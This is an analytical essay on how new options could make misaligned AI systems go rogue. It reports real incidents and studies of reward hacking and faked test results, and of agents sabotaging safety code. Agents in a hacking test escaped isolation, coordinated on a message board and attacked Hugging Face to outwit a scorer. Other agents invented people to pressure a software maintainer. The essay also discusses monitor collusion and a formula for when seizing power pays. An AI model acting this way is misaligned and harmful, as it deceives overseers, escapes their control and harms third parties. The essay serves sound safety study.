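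Choosing the best of $n$ answers is a literal way to widen an option set. Suppose that in the first curve $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, which are made-up values. The answers are then best when the scorer chooses among about 150, and all the benefit is gone when it chooses among about 24 million. On this curve, adding options eventually causes harm, but only when their number is enormous.

Gao and colleagues also found that bigger scoring models, trained on more data, allowed more improvement before the decline. Using a bigger language model to write the answers did not make the decline start noticeably sooner. This is encouraging because greater capability alone did not make the faulty goal more harmful. But all the answers were text of the same general kind, so the experiment did not test what happens when an invention gives a system a different kind of option.

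### Cheating on tests

By 2025, language models could work on long programming tasks and come up with their own ways to complete them, which sometimes involved cheating. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, described examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30 per cent) on one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7 per cent) on a larger and more varied set. METR suggested that o3 may have cheated more on the first set because it could see the code that calculated its score.

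If that explanation is right, this comparison is closer to the scenario than the traffic experiment is, because the same model, with the same training, cheated about forty times as often where it could see a way to cheat. Misunderstanding of the user's intent doesn't explain the cheating well. When METR described one of the cheats to o3 and asked ten times whether the user had intended it, o3 answered no every time. However, the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, and METR had not designed them to isolate the effect of seeing a way to cheat.

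Newer models do not always cheat more than older ones. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude 4 that Claude Opus 4 was on average 67 per cent less likely than its earlier model Claude Sonnet 3.7 to write code that merely satisfied the tests. A year later, METR (2026) found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR gave no rate, and warned that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

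Sol's cheating had a large effect on METR's measurements. METR estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails half the time. When METR counted cheating as failure, its estimate for Sol was about 11 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was more than 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. When it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates sound. Counting every completed task as a success would have greatly exaggerated what Sol could do without cheating.

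METR was nevertheless somewhat reassured that the model cheated so openly. OpenAI had not trained the model to hide its reasoning, and the company's monitoring had caught the incidents it shared. METR said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

An Anthropic study of November 2025 suggests that cheating can also spread into other kinds of misbehaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that Anthropic knew allowed such cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests unrelated to programming marks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project that would help detect cheating, it tried to sabotage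 the code 12 per cent of the time. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning included plans to appear better behaved than it was.

Further training on ordinary conversations restored good behaviour in conversation, but the model still misbehaved in some longer tasks where it used tools. This is a laboratory example of a correction that covers only the situations in which people apply it. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked much better. It cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, probably because it no longer learned to associate cheating with being a system that defies its developers.

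Given this study, a developer who sees a system cheat on small programming tasks cannot assume that its misalignment is limited to programming. The study isn't an example of a system with a fixed goal gaining new options, however, because training changed the model's dispositions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and in each one an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in public products.

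METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without the internet. The agents shared an internal service for installing software, and some found a way to use it to leave one another messages and reach the outside world. About 1,200 agents joined an improvised message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

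Most of the agents were trying to get a passing score they could not get honestly. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the hacking. But they believed a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any code they had obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions to the tasks.

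No such scorer existed. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have received full marks on the first night by handing in the codes. They avoided a small fraud because they thought a check would block it, then went on to a much larger one. This closely resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, even though the obstacle was imaginary.

The timing of the attack is the best evidence that new options changed the agents' behaviour. On 10 July, some agents were already trying to get into private datasets at Hugging Face. Early the next morning, one agent showed the others that a break-in was feasible. Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. Their capabilities and assigned tasks had not changed, and no one retrained them that morning. Many also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was wrong and outside the scope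 of their task.

The message board also gave the agents more options. They divided up the work, shared discoveries, and reached some results that Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-lived agent would probably not have reached alone. A safety test on a single agent would not have revealed these options.

Other facts about the incident fit the scenario less well. The option was not entirely new to the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the model had practised similar behaviour on a smaller scale. OpenAI had trained it during a period when agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet through the same service. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model, it probed its surroundings in forbidden ways increasingly often, partly because this sometimes earned a reward.

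It is also unclear what goal the agents had. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is odd for a system that seeks only a high score for itself. Agents on the board gave one another assignments, and OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents when it gives them a tool for doing so. Some of the 700 may have joined in because another agent asked them to.

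There was also no long quiet period. In May, OpenAI's staff noticed an agent using an earlier message board, and on 27 June an alert led them to an earlier run of ExploitGym, which they decided not to stop. People underestimated these warning signs. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the set-up and instructions of its public product, it found that attempts to compromise its systems could fall more than 100-fold. So the same model can behave very differently depending on its instructions, and the July figures do not describe ordinary use.

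Much of the detail also comes from an imperfect source, GPT-5.6 Sol. The three investigators relied on it heavily because there was far too much material for them to read, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They say they could not rule out deception by their own assistants. The investigation was also limited to seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI, and did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

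### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident two weeks later. It was running a hacking exercise on simulated networks and had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. As at OpenAI, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking were off. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving the system.

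According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The ten runs were not independent events, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents picked up instructions and accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

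Unclear instructions explain some of this. According to OpenAI's account of the tests, the prompt identified the simulated networks as the target and named several systems that were off limits, but did not tell the agents what they could and could not do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the exercise. An agent that does so may only be doing what it thinks its instructions require. Such cases are evidence about poorly written instructions, and if every case were like them, the tests would have little bearing on ticking-time-bomb scenarios.

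But AISI reports that in some runs, agents acted this way even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. Those runs are more relevant because the agents abandoned a workable honest route. And even vague permission to use the internet doesn't naturally extend to inventing people to deceive a stranger. Some doubt remains about what the agents understood, since AISI could not establish when they realised they were dealing with real people.

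AISI had given earlier models the same internet access and judged the risk acceptable, and it says that it did not reconsider quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The newer models could think of and carry out things that earlier models could not, so the same access gave them more options. This supports the idea that a safeguard can become inadequate even if nobody changes it. But Mythos 5 is a different model from its predecessors, so it may also have had different goals.

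### One model, two results

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, is an early example of what happens after a developer tries to correct such behaviour. The security company Socket summarises the results in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while Astra never did.

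Then, on 28 September, AISI published a new test, run entirely in simulations, in which Astra carried out unauthorised *supply-chain attacks* more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks involve tampering with software that other people will use. Socket adds that OpenAI's own system card describes independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks of this kind and created fake identities.

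OpenAI's correction may have taught Astra to respect the kinds of boundary that appear in OpenAI's test but not boundaries in general, as we would expect from the argument about patches. Or Astra may be a better hacker, finding attacks that earlier models would have missed even if it is no more willing than they were to break the rules. The results so far don't show which explanation is right.

OpenAI qualified its result in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

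All of these cases come from a few months of unusually close scrutiny, so it is hard to know how typical they are. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That total would be alarming out of a thousand opportunities but rather reassuring out of a billion, and no one has published a count of the times when agents gained new access and behaved as before.

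The goals in the incidents were at least easy to recognise. Before the incidents, Carlsmith had observed that AI systems had not yet gone rogue in pursuit of strange long-term goals of their own. That still seems true of the agents in July, which took extraordinary steps to pass the test in front of them.

### What no experiment has tested

No published experiment has taken a capable AI system with a long record of good work, left the system unchanged, and given it a new option that served its goal better than good work did. The video-game agents come closest to having a fixed goal in a changed world, but they could not reason about their options. The agents at OpenAI could reason very well, but many of them had tasks that they could not complete honestly. The systems in the forty-year story can still earn high marks by serving people when they find a better option, so the OpenAI agents'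 behavior is not good evidence of what these systems would do.

Researchers could run a modest version of the missing experiment now. They could withhold a useful tool throughout training, check that the system works honestly for some months, and then give the tool to an isolated copy. The tool would let the system score higher by undermining the task's real purpose, while honest work remained possible and well rewarded. If the researchers repeated this with many tools and published all the results, including those where behaviour didn't change, they could estimate how often a new option changes behaviour. They could also test whether unfamiliar tools cause more trouble than improved versions of old ones, as the calculations in the previous section suggest.

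Testing whether AI systems would seek lasting power would be much harder. The agents at OpenAI and AISI were trying to score well on tasks that would end within days, and keeping permanent control of a company's servers would not have helped them. Developers cannot stage some triggers, such as a real chance to take permanent control of a power grid, and a capable system may recognise a simulated one. Companies also replace their models every few months and have no forty-year record to examine.

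## Which advances give AI systems new options

On the morning of the attack on Hugging Face, one agent discovered that a break-in would work and told the others. The agents gained this option without a new invention or a new password. Other options appear only after an invention, or after people grant a system more power. New options have five main sources: greater intelligence, wider access and authority, new science and technology, the ability of AI and robots to keep themselves running without human labour, and cooperation among many copies of a system. People would get much more warning of some of these than of others. A company can connect an AI system to its bank account in a minute, but a robot industry takes years to build and is hard to hide.

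### Greater intelligence

A more intelligent system finds options that already existed. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, mentions an example in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory blog, July 2026). An OpenAI model had recently disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. The arrangements of points that disprove it had always been possible, but generations of mathematicians had missed them.

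Barak also notes that standard game theory gives each player a fixed set of moves that both sides know. A much more intelligent player may have strategies that a defender has never thought of, so the defender's list of forbidden moves will not include them.

A system's intelligence can jump when its developer replaces its model with a newer one, and AI now helps developers produce new models sooner. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an 11-week investigation by METR. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, although people still direct the research. Outsiders cannot check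 much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Self-reports like these are unreliable, but even an accurate one would be compatible with a much smaller overall gain. If AI makes a share $c$ of the work $k$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-c) + c/k}.$$

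When $c$ is one half and $k$ is 12, research goes about 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could only double the speed of research. Thomas Kwa of METR uses similar reasoning to argue that faster coding alone speeds up research by a limited amount, though some of his colleagues disagree. The limit rises steeply as AI learns to do the remaining work. If $c$ reached 0.9, the same twelvefold gain would make research 5.7 times as fast.

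OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, gives some idea of how much research AI agents cannot yet do on their own. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for two-to-four-hour research tasks, and from 13 to 35 per cent for four-to-eight-hour ones. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. Researchers credited people with every central idea in the early training of GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers described working out ideas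 in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant.

Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by a naive extrapolation from METR's findings, AI will develop its own successors in less than a year. OpenAI's figures suggest it will take longer, because agents fail at one part of that work three times out of four and so cannot yet do all of it alone.

### Access and authority

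People also create new options for an AI system when they give it a password, a budget or permission to act without approval. This can happen in seconds and needs no technical advance. People can usually withdraw what they granted if they remember granting it and understand what it allows.

An AI system's options become harder to understand as it gains permissions. An AI that can only order laboratory supplies has limited power, as does one that can only approve invoices. If a company merges the two jobs to save money, the combined system can buy anything without outside approval. Managers tend to consider permissions one at a time, but ten permissions can combine in about a thousand ways.

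By October 2026, according to Infobae, each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Nobody can carefully review that much work in a day, so researchers must be trusting some of it or having other agents check it. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra said she would like companies to show directly how much they rely on AI to check AI's work, and suggested publishing the share of their code changes that AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed.

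### New science and technology

Inventions add options that nobody had before, however clever. The machines in the forty-year story are an example, even though a housing laboratory built them for its own purposes. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that some inventions would by default devastate civilisation, is a broader version of the same worry.

A discovery can be sudden, but putting it to use at scale normally takes years of building. Machines that copy themselves would be an exception. If one could make a copy of itself each day, and every copy did the same, there would be about a million after 20 days.

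Tiny machines that copy themselves are still speculative, though bacteria show that something tiny can build copies of itself from common materials. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra suggests that highly intelligent AI systems might direct people and robots in laboratories until they had created small, partly biological machines of this kind. Lee replies that enough intelligent AI would probably work something out eventually, but that it could take decades. Earlier in the debate, he points out that aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, yet engineers are nowhere near building a bird that can land on a branch. He thinks the human body may be just as hard to match.

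### Doing without human labour

In the story, the systems had to look after people because they needed miners, repair crews and chip workers. Almost any AI system with a long-term goal has the same reason for restraint today. If everyone died, power stations and data centres would break down, and the system would stop running before it achieved much. Once machines can do these jobs, this reason disappears, whatever the system's goal.

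AI systems' dependence on human labour offers limited protection even now. If a system will complete its goal by tonight, a power failure next month won't affect that goal. A system with a longer-term goal needs people to keep working, but they don't have to be free or happy. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world while still relying on people for important physical work.

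Cotra describes the end of this reliance in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), an essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make those into chips. The robots and factories must already be in place, so a brilliant AI without them may not qualify. Cotra thinks AI might reach this point within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

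The number of people that AI needs could become dangerously small long before it reaches zero. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running. If that number fell to a few thousand, AI systems might be able to take over with the help of only that many people, willing or coerced. Those people might not need special skills, because an AI could watch through head-mounted cameras and tell them what to do. Lee agrees that AI could direct a society in this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, but he thinks it would still take far more than a thousand people because the work is spread across the world. If a mine in Chile has a job that robots can't do, for example, somebody has to be there to do it.

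Humanoid robots are selling fast, but most do not work in factories or warehouses. Makers shipped just over 13,000 in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Counterpoint found that over 60 per cent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, performance, data production or research, while 13 per cent went into manufacturing and 5 per cent into logistics. TechNode (2026) instead reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70 per cent, perhaps because it counts robots that greet visitors as "commercial". In Chinese factories, humanoids are only half as efficient as people, according to MERICS, a research institute that studies China.

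TechNode gives a forecast of 60,000 robot shipments for 2026. If shipments then doubled every year, cumulative shipments would pass ten million in 2033. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts only about 510,000 a year by 2030, roughly half of what doubling would give. Ten million robots would be useless for this purpose if they kept breaking. Lee considers repair one of the largest obstacles, along with hands that cannot match human touch. A robot might go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out, while a human body can work for decades.

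A robot's durability helps determine whether robots could maintain their numbers without people. Let $L$ be the hours of useful work a robot does in its lifetime, and let $H$ be the hours of robot work needed to build its replacement and do its share of maintaining the mines, power stations and chip plants. Without people, the robot population shrinks if $L/H$ is below one and can grow if it is above one. As a made-up example, if $H$ is 2,500 and $L$ is 2,000, only about a tenth of the robots are left after ten generations. If $L$ is 3,000 instead, there are about six times as many as at the start. An upgrade that looks routine, such as a better elbow motor, could therefore end the need for people.

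If robots cannot do some essential job, $H$ is infinite and durability makes no difference. Chip-making may involve many such jobs. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much depends on what particular workers know about particular machines. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that later systems will be better at working things out by trial and error. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones, is preparing to supply, but Lee doubts that a lack of routine labour is limiting production. Both forecasts will rest heavily on intuition until someone measures how much of TSMC's work machines already do, which Cotra would like to see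 done.

People might not notice when AI becomes able to run an industry without them. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses *adequacy* for the point at which machines can keep an industry going, however badly, with no people at all. Modern farming has not reached it, since tractors and harvesters need people to run them. She thinks AI research is close to it or may just have passed it, but nobody would find out, because no company would hand its research over to AI that could barely do it. The physical economy could go through a similar period, with people still doing odd jobs and nobody sure how easily machines could replace them.

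The AI systems might not be sure either whether they could manage without people. A system that acted on a mistaken belief that it could would not survive, so it has a good reason to wait until it has a wide margin of safety. It could therefore go on behaving as before for years after it stopped depending on people.

### Many copies working together

A group of copies of an AI system can divide a long job, watch many places at once and share what each has learned. The copies gain these options as soon as they can communicate, as the agents did in July when they found a shared service they could use as a message board.

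People increasingly use one AI system to check another, and cooperation among the systems could also take that option away. Barak thinks such checks work for now. In his view, current models misbehave in ways connected with their assigned task, so a model doing a job and a model watching it do not secretly work towards the same end. If five monitors each independently miss 20 per cent of violations, only about 0.03 per cent of violations will get past all five. If the monitors collude, adding more does not help. Copies of the same model may also have the same blind spots, and would then miss the same violations without colluding.

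After the attack on Hugging Face, developers cannot assume that agents with separate tasks won't work together. But those agents were all taking the same test, which gave them an obvious common interest. A monitor with a different job might not have joined them. In a 2025 debate, Cotra raised the more serious possibility that powerful systems with similar faults in their goals might coordinate to undermine human control.

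### How much warning would people get?

Cotra's opponent in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* was the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argues that the outside world slows AI down. He says a system has to make mistakes in real organisations to learn to book travel or run an office reliably. That takes time, especially where mistakes are expensive and people don't want to be test subjects. Self-driving cars fit this pattern. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent.

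If Narayanan is right, people should get plenty of warning. Weak systems would misuse new options in small ways before strong ones could do so on a large scale, and society could build defences gradually. He adds that this depends on researchers measuring the right things.

Cotra thinks companies could avoid much of the slow learning by training systems on games, code and simulations. A system that had learned to notice its own mistakes and pick up new skills from a few examples might need little practice in the outside world. Progress would also compound as AI improved AI software, the better AI helped design and manufacture chips, and robots eventually built more chips and robots. She told 80,000 Hours that AI will probably surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s, and that it might control enough machinery to produce more of itself within another year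 or two.

On this account, most of the warning would come from inside AI companies, perhaps only a year ahead. Cotra says that once AI has automated its own research, progress that would otherwise take ten years or more could happen in one or two. A regulator who inspected systems once a year would then find several years' worth of new options each time. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is worried enough about the pace to hope the industry slows down.

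In 2025 Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if he could look inside the companies and see AI systems leading teams, handling purchases and moving large sums of money. He said it would substantially change his views. The assessment by METR, where Cotra now works, gives a partial look inside. It found that research was faster, as she had predicted, but that people were in charge. The evidence from late 2026 therefore favours Cotra on the speed of AI research, but it favours Narayanan and Lee on the physical world, where robots can sing and dance but rarely work in factories.

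A ticking-time-bomb scenario could happen even if progress is slow, as in the story, where it took forty years. Real-world testing reveals the failures that occur while AI systems still need people. A robot industry could therefore test carefully at every step for decades as it approached the point where $L/H$ equals one, and pass that point without finding any failures.

### Do defenders gain as much?

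Progress also gives new options to people who want to prevent harm. Barak thinks AI will end up helping defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Much software is insecure because programmers' time is expensive and companies prefer to spend it on new features. If AI makes coding almost free, companies can have both new features and better security. AI could also prove mathematically that important programs don't have certain faults, and provide round-the-clock security for a small hospital that could never afford the staff. Barak expects attackers to do well for a time, because they may adopt the tools sooner.

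Narayanan also thinks cybersecurity is in fairly good shape, but he would like proper measurements. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a two-year contest ending in 2016 in which automated systems attacked and defended one another within seconds. As far as he knows, nobody has repeated it.

Barak is less sure about biology. Attackers need materials and equipment as well as information, which makes attacks rare, and early detection and rapid vaccines would help defenders. But vaccines have to be manufactured, delivered and given to people one at a time, whereas a software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. A two-month delay that may be acceptable for a minor software fault could be disastrous in an epidemic.

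AI systems can gain some of the new options without attacking anything. When a robot takes over from a repair crew, for example, the crew's employer has probably paid for it. Better security would therefore not keep the AI system dependent on people.

The argument also holds only if the defenders' AI systems are on the defenders' side. Barak suggests that if good actors have more computing power than bad ones and use it wisely, they can keep the advantage in many areas. In a ticking-time-bomb scenario, the misaligned systems run on the good actors' computers, where they write the security updates and watch the networks. More computing power for defence could therefore mean more for those systems. Barak answers that AI monitors can be trusted as long as they do not collude. He believes that enough investment can make misalignment shrink as systems become more capable, but he says this remains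 to be seen.

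## When seizing power becomes the better choice for an AI

A misaligned AI system that gains the means to take control may have no reason to use them unless it prefers the likely result to what it would get by carrying on as before. An AI *goes rogue* when it tries to gain or keep power in ways that people did not intend and would not accept, and a *rogue option* is an option to do this. Carlsmith's 2021 report relied on the hypothesis that intelligent planners will by default have reasons to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. In a later essay, Carlsmith says this idea was too vague, since other reasons can outweigh a reason to seek power. He sets out three groups of conditions that must hold before an AI goes rogue, concerning its agency, motivation and incentives.

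### Plans and long-term aims

To seize power by choice, an AI system must be able to search for plans, judge them by some criteria and carry them out. Its behaviour must also result from such a search. For example, a language model that writes a bank robber's plan for a short story is not following that plan. Finally, the system's search must find a rogue option, and the system must stick to its plan long enough to finish it.

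To have a motive for seizing power, an AI system has to care at least a little about what happens in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. Carlsmith gives the example of a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computers would help, but it may not have time to hack into any. The period needed depends on how quickly the system can take power, so progress can remove the protection of a short time horizon without making the system more patient. A system that cares only about this month's marks will ignore the possibility of seizing a data centre if that takes a year, but may find it attractive if it takes an afternoon.

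Carlsmith expects ordinary commercial development to produce AI systems that meet most of these conditions. An assistant that can run a company or manage a pension has to make plans, follow them and care about results years away. He sees no strong commercial case for systems that care about the future without any time limit, but developers might produce one by accident, for example by training a system to avoid harm without specifying how far ahead it should look. He is much less sure that the third group of conditions, the incentives, would hold by default.

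### Comparing the options

Carlsmith analyses an AI's incentives by comparing its best rogue option with its best alternative. He imagines an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on that chance and on four attitudes: how content she is with her job (*satisfaction*), how much she wants the money in those circumstances (*ambition*), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (*inhibition*), and how much she fears getting caught (*failure aversion*).

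We can combine these in a formula. Let $C$ be the value of cooperating, $S$ the value of success minus whatever the system dislikes doing on the way, and $F$ the value of failure. If the system puts its chance of success at $p$, going rogue is worth $pS + (1-p)F$ on average. As long as $S$ is greater than $F$, this is more than $C$ when

$$p > \frac{C - F}{S - F}.$$

Suppose an AI system runs a port. It values its present situation at 60, a failed takeover attempt at 0, and permanent control of the port at 100. It can only get control by blacking out the city, including its hospitals, and it values doing this at −60. So $S$ is 100 − 60 = 40, which is less than the 60 it already has, and it will cooperate even if it is certain the blackout would work.

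Then the port installs electronic locks and automatic cranes. The system could now take control one night by changing the access codes, a method it dislikes by only 10. This raises $S$ to 90, and the system will go rogue if it thinks its chance of success is above 67 per cent. If it had put the chance at 70 per cent all along, the new locks would change its behaviour, even though it is no stronger and its goals are the same. A trigger can therefore be a path to power that the system finds more acceptable, as well as one that is more reliable.

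Other changes move the threshold too:

| Situation | $C$ | $S$ | $F$ | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout is the only path | 60 | 40 | 0 | No chance is enough |
| New locks offer a milder path | 60 | 90 | 0 | 67% |
| The system likes its present situation more | 80 | 90 | 0 | 89% |
| The system fears failure more | 60 | 90 | −90 | 83% |
| The system expects to lose its position soon | 10 | 90 | 0 | 11% |

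The last row shows how people could set off the danger by accident. If they announce that they will shut the system down next month, it has little left to lose. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes a similar effect, *limited liability*, in an AI assistant whose user may give up on it. If the user does, the conversation ends and the assistant faces no further consequences, but the user may have to live with the damage from a bad answer. A port system that knows it will be switched off if its attempt to seize power fails may likewise ignore the harm the attempt would do to the city.

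All these numbers are made up, and nobody knows how to measure such values in a real AI system. The chance of success is also only the system's estimate. If the system compares thousands of plans and picks the most promising, that plan will probably be less promising than it looks, an effect called the optimizer's curse. A real system might therefore act too soon and fail. Some inhibitions may be absolute, so that no prize is large enough to overcome them.

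### If the AI is almost sure to win

Much of the classic writing on AI risk avoids these complications by assuming a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger version than Bostrom's, in which an AI can take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Because the AI is nearly certain to succeed, its fear of failure hardly matters. Its inhibitions also matter much less, because it can probably find a path that avoids whatever it dislikes. For example, an AI that won't kill or lie might still use honest persuasion or buy what it needs. Then $p$ is close to one and $S$ is close to the full value of the prize, so the AI goes rogue if it values ruling the world even slightly more than its present situation.

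Almost any unmet wish could create that slight preference. A system that rates cooperation at 99 and world control at 100 would still take over if it were more than 99 per cent sure of success and had no objection to the method. The classic argument therefore needs to assume little about what the AI wants.

Carlsmith thinks it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligent AI would have such an advantage if capabilities rose very fast. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist by then, and people could have used them to strengthen computer security and monitor the new system. Rival companies would have powerful systems of their own. It is also unclear how much one superintelligent system could do against many fast systems that are only somewhat cleverer than people.

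Without the assumption, power is still useful, so a misaligned AI still has some reason to seek it. But whether it goes rogue depends on all the terms in the formula, which will differ between systems and change over time. A version of the classic argument can still apply if many AI systems could easily take over together. Cooperation may be hard if they have different goals or cannot trust one another. If a plan needs five systems, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all five join is only 59 per cent. This calculation offers little reassurance about copies of one model, because they would probably all make the same decision.

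### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove that AI systems would tend to seek power whatever their goals. The best-known results are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). Turner, Smith and colleagues model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. They define the agent's power in a state as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged across many possible goals. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with most things they might want.

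A simple case shows how the proof works. An agent at a fork can go left, where it will be switched off, or right, where it can choose among three final states. It cares only about which final state it reaches. If we rank the four final states, including being switched off, in every possible order, the agent's favourite is on the right three times out of four. So going right is best for most goals, even though the agent has no particular wish to survive. With 500 final states on the right, its favourite would be there 500 times out of 501.

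Turner and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds whenever the states an agent can still reach after one action include a copy of those it can reach after another. Many environments in which an agent can be switched off have this structure, because "switched off" is a single state the agent cannot leave.

The theorems describe the best possible behaviour for a given reward, which training may not produce. Turner and colleagues left learned behaviour to future work and made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, does not assume optimal behaviour. It requires only that a system be *retargetable*, meaning roughly that adjusting its settings could point it at any of the available outcomes, so it covers many more kinds of system. But both results count goals by shuffling them, and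 developers do not choose goals at random, so if training reliably produced goals from the quarter that favour going left, the agent would go left.

The power in these theorems can also be very modest. An agent that goes right has kept some options open, which is far less power than taking over a port would give it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse: that power may help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent may in fact pursue power, and that it may pursue so much power that, if it succeeded, people would permanently lose control of their future. He argues that neither the theorems nor the usual informal arguments establish the last claim. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about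 other people, fairness and the law.

According to Thorstad, seizing power also becomes the better choice only if the system gives far too little weight to people losing power, or so much weight to something else that it outweighs this. In the formula, this means very weak inhibition or very strong ambition. A system with a smaller flaw, such as valuing green tea slightly too highly, is misaligned but has no reason to overthrow anyone.

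Thorstad doubts that training will produce either, because language models understand morality well. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give every living person tumours for its research. The model refused and gave sensible reasons. This answers the old worry that a machine would take such an order literally because it didn't know better, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do. In the attack on Hugging Face, many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was wrong and took part anyway.

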